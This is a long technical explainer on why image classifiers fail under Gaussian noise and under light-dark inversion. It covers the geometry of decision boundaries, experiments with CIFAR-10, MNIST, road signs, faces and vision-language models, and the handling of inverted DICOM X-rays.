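Gaussian noise moves an image a long way, but very little of that movement is towards the decision boundary. The typical length of the noise is σ√n. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.1 moves it about 5.54. If a linear classifier gets 1% of these noisy copies wrong, the nearest misclassified image is 0.23 from the clean image, about 1/24 as far. For a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with the same σ has length 38.8, but at the same error rate the nearest misclassified image is still 0.23 away.

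*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes this with a sphere. In high dimensions, nearly all noisy copies of an image lie close to a sphere of radius σ√n around it. A flat boundary cuts off the part of the sphere where the classifier is wrong. Most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a plane that cuts off just 1% of the surface must pass very near the centre. For CIFAR-10, the plane's distance from the centre is about 4% of the radius.

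To test whether trained networks behave this way, Ford and colleagues estimated the σ at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies of each test image, and the distance from the image to the nearest misclassified input. They searched for that input with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the network's error. For a linear classifier, the distance would be 2.33σ. Most images had distances close to this value for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including ones trained on noise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with misclassified inputs farther away than predicted.

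Each plotted point was a median over 50 images, and the agreement is looser for single images. For one CIFAR-10 image, the half-space model predicted a mistake at 0.081 and the search found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the prediction was 0.246. A search for one specific wrong class found a mistake at 0.189, but a search that allowed any wrong class found one at 0.024. With noise at σ = 0.08, as used here, a flat boundary that close would cause errors in 38% of noisy copies. Ford and colleagues report only the share that the network labelled "miniature poodle", 0.1%, so the total error rate could be higher. Unless it was at least about 38%, the boundary near that panda is not flat.

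Random draws of noise can miss errors even when the errors fill a half-space, which is half of all space. With a margin of 0.233 and σ = 0.05, finding a single error takes about 630,000 draws on average. This is a counterexample to the argument in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (June 2026) that adversarial errors must occupy a very small volume because otherwise a few random draws would find one.

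The two descriptions are compatible if "volume" means volume close to the image. Within a distance of 0.5 of a CIFAR-10 image, a half-space that starts 0.233 away fills less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the volume. So if random noise produces no mistakes, we still can't tell whether the mistakes form small isolated pockets or one large region. Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through image space, and in several slices, a mistake found with noise and one found by search were in the same large region. Other slices looked more complicated.

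### How flat must the boundary be?

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) had already extended the linear result to curved boundaries. It proved that if the boundary is flat enough, a step in a random direction must be roughly √n times the margin to change the label. It also studied a mixed case, in which an attacker picks the worst direction within a random m-dimensional subspace. The step must then be about √(n/m) times the margin, which equals the margin when m = n because the attacker can move in any direction.

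A test of this prediction used four convolutional networks, with 1,000 images for each. For m between n/4 and n/100, the average step was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted step.

However, the proof requires a very flat boundary. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature where the boundary bends most, as 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against it on either side. For a purely random direction and n = 150,528, curvature times margin must be no more than about 1.3 millionths. Their curvature estimates met the condition for m around n/1,000, which is still about 150 dimensions for an ImageNet image, so the measurements support the theory better for partly random noise than for fully random noise.

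Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, replaced the curvature condition with the simpler requirement that the boundary near the image fit between two parallel planes. For a linear classifier, the σ that causes 1% error is exactly 0.43 times the margin, and their bounds put it between 0.33 and 1.10 times the margin. The bounds widen as the gap between the planes grows.

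### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The half-space model is an approximation for neural networks, but a related result holds for any classifier. Let E be the set of points that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of an image lands in E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that if μ is below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to E ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

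where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In words, among all error sets that noise hits equally often, a half-space keeps the noisy copies farthest from a mistake. A more general form gives the share of noisy copies within any distance ε of a mistake:

P(distance to E ≤ ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

If a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within a distance of 0.23 of a misclassified image, and at least 95% lie within 0.4. Training can raise these limits only by lowering the error rate under noise. At σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the typical noisy copy to be more than 5 from a misclassified image.

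The inequality limits the distance from *noisy* images to the nearest error, but sets no definite limit for the clean image. A classifier that was right everywhere within a distance of 5.7 from a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond it would make about 1% errors at σ = 0.1, just like the linear classifier, but its margin on the clean image would be 5.7 instead of 0.23. The link between noise errors and mistakes near clean images is therefore an empirical observation about trained networks, and it might not hold for a different kind of network.

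Ford and colleagues also compared five networks with the bound. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for the nearest mistake to each copy. All five networks were close to the bound, so at their error rates the nearest mistakes could not have been much farther away.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, covers a similar bound for data spread over a high-dimensional sphere. It calls the result "a warning about geometry, not a proof" that robust classification of real images is impossible. It also describes problems for which robust classifiers exist but can't be found by any efficient statistical-query algorithm, a broad class of algorithms. Geometry may therefore be only part of the reason that networks misclassify images so close to ordinary ones.

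### Which part of the noise does the damage?

If only movement towards the boundary matters, noise should do more harm when concentrated in directions that the network uses. Franceschi and colleagues made this precise for Gaussian noise that varies in strength between pixels or is correlated between them. For a linear classifier, σ in the error formula becomes the standard deviation of the noise along w.

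Franceschi and colleagues checked the theory by adding noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet images. For the network VGG-19, the noise needed to change 15% of the labels was mostly within a factor of two of √n times the margin. Images with many white pixels often tolerated more noise than this. The researchers suggest that white pixels are often background, so noise added to them is not in a typical direction relative to the boundary.

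*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes the directions in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies are fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, but Gaussian noise has the same energy at every frequency on average. As noise increases, it therefore obscures fine detail long before it affects broad shapes.

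This matters because networks learn to use fine detail, which helps to identify objects. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet images with the low frequencies removed. The networks scored above 50%, although people could see almost nothing in the images. They also added one wave pattern at a time to ordinary test images, and found that a CIFAR-10 network without any defence was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. This test was harsh because each pattern had a strength of 4, while noise with σ = 0.1 adds each pattern at a strength of only about 0.1.

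Putting a filter in front of the network tests this more directly. The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet without noise and average accuracy over the five severity levels of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76.2% | 44.9% | 31.3 |
| Low frequencies only | 70.8% | 49.0% | 21.9 |
| Lowest frequencies removed | 75.0% | 39.8% | 35.2 |

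The frequency account predicts this order, but the effect is modest. The low-frequency filter kept 45 × 45 of the 224 × 224 frequencies, which removed about 96% of the noise energy, but accuracy under noise rose by only 4 points. Based on the half-space model, the gain may be small because the remaining 4% of the noise falls on exactly the frequencies that the filtered network must use.

Frequency content alone also doesn't reliably predict how a network handles other corruptions. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as the fog in CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog has structure that random noise lacks, so the two can look very different even when they have the same energy at each frequency.

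### Why does accuracy fall all the way to chance?

A single half-space cannot explain the end of the noise curve, because its error rate never exceeds 50%, while networks with ten classes can fall to 10% accuracy. Accuracy can fall this far partly because each image has nine boundaries around it, one for each rival class. If the boundary with rival class k is at distance dₖ, a linear classifier's error is at least the largest of the nine values Φ(−dₖ/σ) and at most their sum. If all nine boundaries are at distance 0.233, the error at σ = 0.1 is between 1% and 9%.

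As σ grows further, the image contributes less and less to a linear classifier's scores, until the noise alone determines the predicted label. Every image then has the same probability pₖ of being assigned to class k. With ten classes, accuracy on a balanced test set is therefore (p₁ + … + p₁₀)/10, which equals the chance level of 10% because the probabilities add up to 1.

Unlike real networks, a linear classifier does not give nearly every image the same label under strong noise, because noise can move an image into the region of any one wrong class at most half the time. AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of images under strong noise. That category combines several ImageNet classes, so the limit does not strictly apply, but such a lopsided result still suggests a nonlinear effect.

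Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offer a mechanism in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As they made test images less like the training images, for instance by adding noise, the signals in the later layers of their networks weakened. The output then depended mostly on the biases, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and the predicted probabilities drifted towards the class frequencies in the training data.

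This would explain both the chance accuracy and the repeated answer. When the classes are about equally common, the constant probabilities are nearly equal, and the classifier chooses the class with the slightly higher probability for almost every image. Kang and colleagues did not test that last step. They also found exceptions to the drift, including adversarial images, and do not yet know exactly when it occurs.

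### What does clipping change?

The formula assumes noise that averages zero at every pixel, but clipping shifts black and white pixels towards grey by about 0.4σ on average. It also reduces the standard deviation of the change in these pixels from σ to 0.58σ, as long as the noise rarely pushes them to the opposite end of the scale.

For an image made up only of black and white pixels, clipping shrinks the random part of the movement towards the boundary to 0.58σ and shifts the pixels towards grey. If the effects of these shifts cancelled out, an image with d = 0.233 would have an error rate of 0.003% at σ = 0.1 instead of 1%. But the shifts may all push towards the boundary, and on a 784-pixel MNIST digit they could then add up to as much as 11σ. Whether clipping reduces or increases errors therefore depends on how the classifier responds to lower contrast. Photographs contain mostly mid-tones,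 so the formula should be more accurate for them under weak noise.

### An MNIST network that breaks the pattern

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist adversarial changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Ford and colleagues found that this network was less accurate under Gaussian noise than an ordinarily trained one, scoring 78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3. The half-space account predicts the opposite, that resistance to small changes should bring resistance to noise.

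The curve has this shape because of the network's first layer. Madry and colleagues found that this layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs max(0, αx − β) for a pixel value x, where α and β are constants. The output is zero for every pixel below a threshold, so small changes to dark pixels disappear. The three filters had different thresholds. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, compared the network with one that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. The median per-pixel change needed to cause a mistake was 0.34 for both.

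Rounding each pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5 protects against an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3, because no black or white pixel can cross the threshold. This protection fails under Gaussian noise, which has no such limit. At σ = 0.1, the chance that a given pixel crosses is about 3 in 10 million. At σ = 0.3 it is 4.8%, so about 37 of the 784 pixels flip from black to white or the reverse. Rounding removes weak noise and amplifies the rare large values, so the network's response is far from linear.

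The distance measure also matters. Schott and colleagues also looked for the smallest change that causes a mistake in straight-line distance, which the half-space formula uses. The median was 1.4 for Madry's network and 1.1 for an undefended one, so the defense had barely widened the margin by this measure. When they searched with Gaussian noise, the medians were about the same, at 5.4 for Madry's network and 5.2 for the undefended one. This search looks for the weakest noise that causes a mistake, so it can miss a difference in average accuracy at a fixed σ.

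Thresholding seems to be a response to training against per-pixel changes on MNIST. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports threshold filters in an MNIST network trained this way, but not in networks trained against changes limited by straight-line distance or by the sum of the pixel changes. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), building fixed thresholds into the first layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed to learn resistance to per-pixel changes. Thresholding works here because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so rounding them loses little. Rounding the pixels of a photograph would erase most of the shading.

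## How much accuracy is lost when light and dark are swapped?

In a 2017 experiment, convolutional networks trained only on ordinary images lost between 36 and 87 percentage points of accuracy on negatives, while people lost one or two points on negative road signs. People have far more trouble with negatives of faces. Open multimodal models from 2025 and 2026 lose less than the convolutional networks did, about 10 points on one general test of image understanding. Researchers have measured the loss from inversion much less often than the loss from noise, so the recent figures are few and rough.

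### The 2017 experiment

Hosseini and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on ordinary images, then tested them on both ordinary images and their negatives. For MNIST they used LeNet-5 (1998), which has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. For CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB road signs they cut down VGG, an ImageNet design built from 3 × 3 filters, to suit images of 32 × 32 pixels. The cut-down networks, MVGG-5 to MVGG-9, are numbered by how many layers with weights they have. They also trained a separate network on greyscale versions of the road signs.

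| Network | Images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on negatives | Loss (points) | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 99.21% | 34.65% | 64.6 | 28% |
| LeNet-5, shifted and reflected digits added to training | MNIST | 99.25% | 12.38% | 86.9 | 3% |
| MVGG-5 | CIFAR-10 | 78.24% | 38.55% | 39.7 | 42% |
| MVGG-6 | CIFAR-10 | 80.86% | 41.66% | 39.2 | 45% |
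| MVGG-7 | CIFAR-10 | 82.78% | 45.51% | 37.3 | 49% |
| MVGG-8 | CIFAR-10 | 83.17% | 46.16% | 37.0 | 49% |
| MVGG-9 | CIFAR-10 | 84.01% | 47.88% | 36.1 | 51% |
| MVGG-8 | GTSRB, colour | 98.54% | 12.66% | 85.9 | 9% |
| MVGG-8 | GTSRB, grey | 98.12% | 12.29% | 85.8 | 9% |

The last column makes the datasets easier to compare, because their chance levels differ. It is the accuracy on negatives minus chance, divided by the accuracy on ordinary images minus chance. Chance is 10% for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3.76% for GTSRB.

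Accuracy on ordinary images is a poor predictor of accuracy on negatives. The networks trained on road signs (GTSRB) were nearly perfect on ordinary images but kept only 9% of their above-chance accuracy on negatives, while the weakest CIFAR-10 network kept 42%. MVGG-8 kept 49% on CIFAR-10 and 9% on GTSRB. Its convolutional layers were the same in both experiments, so the difference must come mostly from the images.

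Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to variety within each class. The birds in CIFAR-10 come in many colours, which pushes a network to rely less on colour, whereas the training pictures of any one road sign are nearly alike. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the variety within a single dataset, and the datasets also differ in their number of classes and the amount of detail in each image. The colour and grey road-sign networks did about equally badly, so colour itself made little difference.

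Increasing the depth from five layers to nine raised accuracy by 5.8 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and by 9.3 points on negatives, but the deepest network still got more than half of the negatives wrong.

### Longer training and more digits

Hosseini and colleagues also tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on ordinary test images closely followed accuracy on the validation images, which are held out from the training set and used to choose settings and decide when to stop. Accuracy on negatives stayed far below both and tended to get worse as training went on. Hosseini and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the kind of image in the training set. Validating on ordinary images doesn't reveal this problem, because accuracy on them looks good throughout training.

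The most surprising figure in the table is the 12.38% accuracy on MNIST negatives. Hosseini and colleagues had added shifted and reflected copies of the digits to the training set, a common way to help a network generalise. This barely changed accuracy on ordinary digits but lowered accuracy on negatives by 22 points. They repeated the experiment several times with similar results. A program that always answered "1", the most common digit in the test set, would score 11.35%, only about one point less than the network.

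They conclude that shifted and reflected copies do not teach a network more about the digits themselves. The extra images still showed bright strokes on a dark background, so they contained no information about negatives and may have made the network more dependent on that arrangement. Because the experiment combined shifts with reflections, it cannot show which of the two lowered accuracy.

Without the extra digits, LeNet-5 recognised about a third of the negatives, and its wrong answers were mostly 4s and 6s. This clustering is much milder than under strong noise, where predictions collapse into one class.

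### People on negative road signs

The ten volunteers who matched road signs to classes lost 1.2 points of accuracy on colour negatives and 1.6 on grey ones. Hosseini and colleagues do not report how much the volunteers' results varied, so the true loss might be zero or several points, but it is very unlikely to be near the 86 points that the networks lost.

The example pictures matter more than the size of the group, because they let the volunteers compare each sign with a picture of every class, while the networks had only their learned weights. The experiment therefore shows only that people can match a negative to its original.

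Hosseini and colleagues think that people do this by searching for the feature that best separates one class from the rest. Their examples are a diamond, an upside-down triangle and an octagon, all made-up signs without their usual colours. A person can identify all three because only one German sign in the set has each shape. A network instead applies its existing filters and picks the class that the result most resembles. The researchers suggest that Matching Networks, which compare a new image with a few labelled ones, might work more like people do, but they did not test this.

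Some of the networks' mistakes may also come from relying on the brightness of a sign's disc. In greyscale, a prohibition sign usually has a dark symbol on a light disc. Its negative has a light symbol on a dark disc, like a blue mandatory sign in greyscale. A network that relies on the disc's brightness would assign the negative to the wrong group of signs, while a person can go by the symbol.

### Faces with reversed contrast

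Road signs are flat and carry printed symbols, but much of what we see in a face is shading, which is hard to interpret in a negative. In *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025) compared people with two networks, AlexNet and VGG19, on faces of ten celebrities. The networks were trained on FaceScrub, a large set of face photographs. Some test images were slightly blurred grey photographs, and others were Mooney faces, which contain only pure black and white.

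| | Blurred grey | Blurred grey, reversed | Mooney | Mooney, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.1% | 69.8% | 76.2% | 53.1% |
| Networks (average of two) | 96.7% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

Reversing the grey photographs lowered people's accuracy by 27 points and the networks' by 73, although both had started at about 97%. The blur can't explain the difference, because it was the same before and after the reversal. With Mooney faces, the networks lost slightly fewer points than people did (20 against 23), but they started at a much lower accuracy, so they lost about half of it while people lost about 30% of theirs. These results come from a conference poster, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

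People's difficulty with reversed contrast is partly specific to faces. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*, showed people computer-rendered heads without colour or skin texture and asked whether each was human or monkey. In a comparable task, people told rendered camels from rendered elephants. Reversing the contrast impaired people's performance more on the faces than on the camels and elephants. Marmosets that had learned the face task also did worse on reversed faces, and the effect was stronger than in people.

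Jeon and colleagues tested ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, on the same faces. Its overall accuracy was only 59% in a task where guessing gives 50%, so we can't learn much from its results about the effect of reversal.

People need more contrast even to notice that a picture contains a face when the face is a negative. *Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization* describes an experiment that recorded people's electrical brain activity while gradually raising the contrast of images. A response specific to faces appeared at 5.1% of full contrast for ordinary images and at 10.8% for negatives. It reached its full-contrast level at 22.6% for ordinary images and at 69% for negatives. Testing people only on high-contrast negatives could therefore make human vision look less sensitive to polarity than it is.

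### Did the networks fail to learn meaning?

Hosseini and colleagues conclude from their results that the networks did not learn the meaning of their training images. A negative has the same edges as the original and shows the same object, so a network that had learned what makes a 7 a 7 should, they argue, recognise the digit in a negative too. They call negatives a kind of "semantic adversarial example", a transformed image that people still recognise but a model does not. An attacker can produce one without access to the model, although anyone who looked at the image would see at once that it had been altered.

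The obvious explanation for the lost accuracy is that negatives lie outside the training data. Every training digit in MNIST is bright on dark, so nothing in the data indicates that a dark digit on a bright background belongs to the same class. Training rewards a network only for labeling bright-on-dark digits correctly, and the network learns to do so.

Hosseini and colleagues make much of this reply themselves. They point out that test images usually lie close to training images, so a network can score well by associating each new image with similar training images. They accept that a network can learn any particular transformation if its training includes it. But they object that a training set can't cover every change a system will encounter in use, and that varied data is expensive to collect for applications such as driverless cars.

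There is little dispute about what the networks did. The main question is whether we should expect a good classifier to cope with a change that was absent from its training. People seem to set that standard, but they are an imperfect comparison because they have spent years reading both dark print on light paper and light print on dark signs, and many have seen film negatives. They see very few negative faces, and their accuracy on faces drops by 27 points. If people recognised objects purely by abstract meaning, the loss should be small for faces too.

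The results for people therefore support the reply, as does the better performance of the networks trained on the more varied CIFAR-10 images. But experience can't easily account for the whole difference between people and networks, because both had learned faces almost entirely from ordinary images and the networks still lost nearly three times as many points. People seem to learn more from the same one-sided experience. This claim is weaker than saying the networks learned no meaning, and it is easier to test. If narrow training data is the main problem, models trained on far more varied images should lose less on negatives.

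### Larger and newer models

There is little evidence on this point. ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C do not include inversion, so the many published results on those benchmarks do not measure its effect. Researchers have probably also avoided the test because inverting a photograph might change its correct ImageNet label. No study appears to have directly updated the 2017 table by testing large convolutional networks, plain vision transformers and CLIP classifiers on negatives of the same photographs.

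A related experiment changed colours without reversing light and dark. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, van Dyck and Gruber (2020) took three networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on 15 photographs of each of seven kinds of primate. They also had 65 people learn from the same photographs. The networks and the people then classified new photographs covered with a strong red, green or blue overlay.

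People's median accuracy was 85.71% on natural images and 80.95% with the overlay. GoogLeNet fell from 80.95% to 52.38%, AlexNet from 76.19% to 38.10%, and ResNet-50 from 76.19% to 23.81%, where chance is about 14%. Each condition had only 21 images, so ResNet-50 got 5 right with the overlay, and the order of the three networks could easily change with another set of images. It is more certain that pretraining on more than a million varied photographs did not make these networks insensitive to colour, but this result does not show how they would do on negatives.

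The most relevant recent figures come from vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which covers general visual understanding, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects. The table gives the average accuracy loss for inversion and for several other image changes that have no adjustable strength.

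| Change to the image | Loss on MMBench (points) | Loss on MMMU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Polarity inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Converted to grey | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Average accuracy on MMBench was about 88% with the original images and about 78% with negatives. Without any image, the models got about 41% right by using the wording of the questions and answers. The original images therefore raised accuracy by about 47 points, and inversion removed 22% of that gain. The 2017 networks, excluding the one trained on shifted digits, lost between 49% and 91% of their above-chance accuracy. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the smaller loss on MMBench is consistent with the idea that broader training helps.

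Part of the 10-point loss may come from the scoring rather than from failed recognition. Inverting an image changes the correct answers to questions about colour, but responses are still scored against the original answers. Swapping the colour channels also gives objects the wrong colours, but it lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points. Most of the loss under inversion therefore probably has another source, such as the reversal of light and dark.

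The loss on MMMU-Pro may be much smaller because the images helped less there to begin with. They raised accuracy by only 12 points on average over the baseline of Saxena and colleagues, and inversion removed 1.4 of those points, or about 12% of the benefit. That is still a smaller share than on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues interpret the smaller loss as a sign that perception depends on absolute colour relationships while reasoning does not, but 1.4 points is about seven questions per model, too few to support a general claim about reasoning.

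Inversion did somewhat more harm than the strongest shot noise, which is plainly visible in the picture. That noise lowered MMBench accuracy by 5 to 13 points depending on the model family, or by about 8.5 points averaged over the nine models. The mildest Gaussian noise in the benchmark had almost no effect on accuracy, and slightly raised it on average.

Inverting only part of an image can be about as harmful as inverting all of it. Solarising an image inverts the pixels above a brightness threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. This lowered MMBench scores by 5.6 points at the mildest setting and about 10 at the strongest. Like the stripe in MNIST-C, solarising can create edges that weren't in the original image, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of polarity.

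Saxena and colleagues report the inversion loss only as an average over the nine models. Other corruptions affected the model families very differently, and inversion may have too. The researchers also did not test the largest commercial models, whose loss could be larger or smaller.

### X-rays stored as negatives

Medical imaging is one field where a classifier can be given negatives by accident. Hospitals store X-rays in a format called DICOM, and each file has a tag that specifies whether low pixel values are displayed as dark (MONOCHROME2) or bright (MONOCHROME1). A program that reads the pixel values but ignores the tag will turn every MONOCHROME1 image into a negative.

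Developers have to correct for this before training or testing a model. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), which describes a model that finds fractures and writes reports, scales the pixel values to the 0 to 1 range and subtracts them from 1 if the tag reads MONOCHROME1. The inversion test applies the same subtraction to normal images. *MIRROR* (2026), which describes another system that writes radiology reports, warns that skipping the correction produces no error message, so a developer can train a model on negatives without noticing.

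The creators of a large public collection of chest X-rays used the tag in the same way, as *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) explains. (It describes the corrected images as having white air and a black area outside the body. That area is also air, and both normally look dark on a chest X-ray, so the wording is probably a slip.)

An X-ray saved as an ordinary picture file may have no tag to check. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence model for pneumonia from chest radiography*, put a small separate network in front of their diagnostic model solely to detect negatives. They trained the small network on 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them inverted. Detecting negatives is easier for chest X-rays than for photographs in general, because nearly all chest X-rays have the same layout of dark lungs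 and bright bones.

Radiologists sometimes invert a chest X-ray because this can make a lesion easier to see where other structures overlap it. *Deep learning-based algorithm for lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* copies this practice by running one network on the ordinary image and another on the inverted one, then combining their outputs.

A stress test of a commercial program shows that leaving an X-ray inverted can affect a medical result. The program, which won a 2017 competition held by the Radiological Society of North America, estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reports that researchers altered 1,425 images from the competition and 1,202 from a collection the program had never seen, and that inversion was one of the changes that significantly increased the error. Santomartino, Putman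 and colleagues (2025), in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, also list inversion among the simple changes that the program did not handle reliably.

Neither account gives the error for swapping light and dark alone. Turning images upside down raised the average error from 6.9 months to 45.2 months, but swapping light and dark could have raised it by much less, or by more.

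## Why can inversion break a network that tolerates noise?

Noise adds a separate random error to each filter response, and later layers can average much of that error away. Inversion reverses the response of every edge filter at once, so averaging does not help. In a linear classifier, a wide margin protects against noise but not against inversion. Convolutional networks can learn to ignore the reversal, but training on ordinary images does little to encourage this.

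### One filter under both changes

A filter with weights w gives an image patch x the response w·x. If S is the sum of the weights, the response to the inverted patch is

w·(1 − x) = S − w·x.

An edge filter subtracts the pixels on one side of the patch from those on the other, so its weights add up to zero. With S = 0, inversion only changes the sign of the response. The rectified linear unit then sets the formerly positive responses to zero and lets the formerly negative ones through. Under noise, the response becomes

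w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ,

where w·δ is a random term with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖.

The next table shows the effects of both changes on a row of six pixels with one edge, from dark on the left to light on the right. The filter (−1, 0, +1) subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. The noise values are plausible draws for σ = 0.1.

| | Pixel values | Responses at pixels 2 to 5 | After the rectifier |
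|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0, 0.60, 0.60, 0 | 0, 0.60, 0.60, 0 |
| Noisy | 0.25, 0.08, 0.12, 0.74, 0.91, 0.87 | −0.13, 0.66, 0.79, 0.13 | 0, 0.66, 0.79, 0.13 |
| Inverted | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0, −0.60, −0.60, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

This filter has ‖w‖ = √2, so the noise in each response has a standard deviation of 0.14. Noise that size would push a response of 0.60 below zero only about once in 90,000 draws. If the edge continues down the image, a later layer can average the responses from nine rows, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.05. In flat areas, the rectified noise averages about 0.06, far below 0.60. But averaging nine rows of the inverted edge gives zero, the same as a flat area without noise.

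A filter that measures brightness, such as (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), behaves differently. It has S = 1, so inversion changes its response from r to 1 − r. This response still passes through the rectifier, but it is now strong for patches that were dark. Small filters seem to consist largely of brightness and gradient components. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) describes networks retrained with only three of the nine components of a 3 × 3 filter: the sum and the horizontal and vertical gradients. Typical networks kept more than 90% of their baseline accuracy.

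### Negatives after standardisation

Normalisation, also called standardisation, replaces a pixel value x with z = (x − m)/s, where m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the training pixels. The inverted pixel then becomes

(1 − x − m)/s = −z + (1 − 2m)/s,

which is a change of sign plus a constant shift. If m = 0.5, the shift disappears. CIFAR-10 comes close to this, with means between 0.45 and 0.49 for the three colours and shifts of at most about 0.4. MNIST digits are mostly black, with m about 0.13 and s about 0.31, so the shift is about 2.4.

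The shift does not change the output of edge filters in the middle of the image, because their weights add up to zero. It can change their output at the border, where many networks pad the image with zeros. Inverting a standardised MNIST digit changes the step from the padding to the background from −0.4 to +2.8, so the inverted digit has a bright frame that no training digit had.

### Equal distance, unequal damage

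Inversion moves an image a distance of √(Σ(1 − 2xᵢ)²). If every pixel of an MNIST digit were pure black or white, the distance would be √784 = 28, which is also the typical length of unclipped noise with σ = 1. Real digits contain some grey, so the average distance is about 27. A CIFAR-10 image has almost four times as many values, but they lie closer to mid-grey, so the average distance is again about 28. Noise of that length in CIFAR-10 has σ = 0.5, five times the σ of the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

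A linear classifier shows how little this distance reveals. Let f(x) = w·x + b be its score and g the uniform mid-grey image. Since g lies exactly halfway between any image and its negative,

f(1 − x) = 2f(g) − f(x).

If the decision boundary passes through g, then f(g) = 0 and inversion flips the sign of every score. An image at distance d from the boundary ends up at distance d on the wrong side.

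Suppose d = 5. By the margin formula, unclipped noise with σ = 1 causes an error about once in 3.5 million draws. Inversion always causes an error, even though it moves the image no farther in total. Doubling the margin would make noise errors even rarer, but it would also put the negative twice as far on the wrong side of the boundary.

Moving the boundary away from g helps only one of the two classes. With more classes, the same formula applies to each class's score, and a negative can keep its correct label only if it belongs to the class the classifier assigns to uniform grey. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports that a linear classifier trained on ordinary MNIST digits got 0% of the negatives right. When negatives were added to the training set, the classifier reached only about 15% accuracy even on the training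 images.

Distance therefore measures neither the direction of the change nor how much evidence survives. With σ = 1, the noise in the response of the filter (−1, 0, +1) has a standard deviation of 1.4, more than the largest response any edge can produce. Inversion keeps every edge at its full height but reverses it, even when the pixels barely change. At a faint edge between 0.45 and 0.55, for example, each pixel changes by only 0.1.

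### Why does inversion have no severity scale?

The obvious way to grade inversion is to blend an image with its negative. If the negative makes up a proportion α of the blend, each pixel becomes

(1 − α)x + α(1 − x) = 0.5 + (1 − 2α)(x − 0.5).

Blending an image with its negative, with weight α on the negative, multiplies the contrast around mid-grey by 1 − 2α. At α = 0.25 the image has half its original contrast, at α = 0.5 it is uniform grey, and at α = 0.75 it is a negative with half the original contrast.

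Accuracy need not fall steadily along this scale. MVGG-9, the best of the 2017 networks on CIFAR-10 negatives, scored 84% on ordinary images (α = 0) and 48% on negatives (α = 1). At α = 0.5 all images are identical, so the network must give them all the same label and score exactly 10%. Its accuracy must therefore fall and then rise again. The linear classifier with its boundary through mid-grey would instead give the same answers until α = 0.5 and the opposite answer for every image after that.

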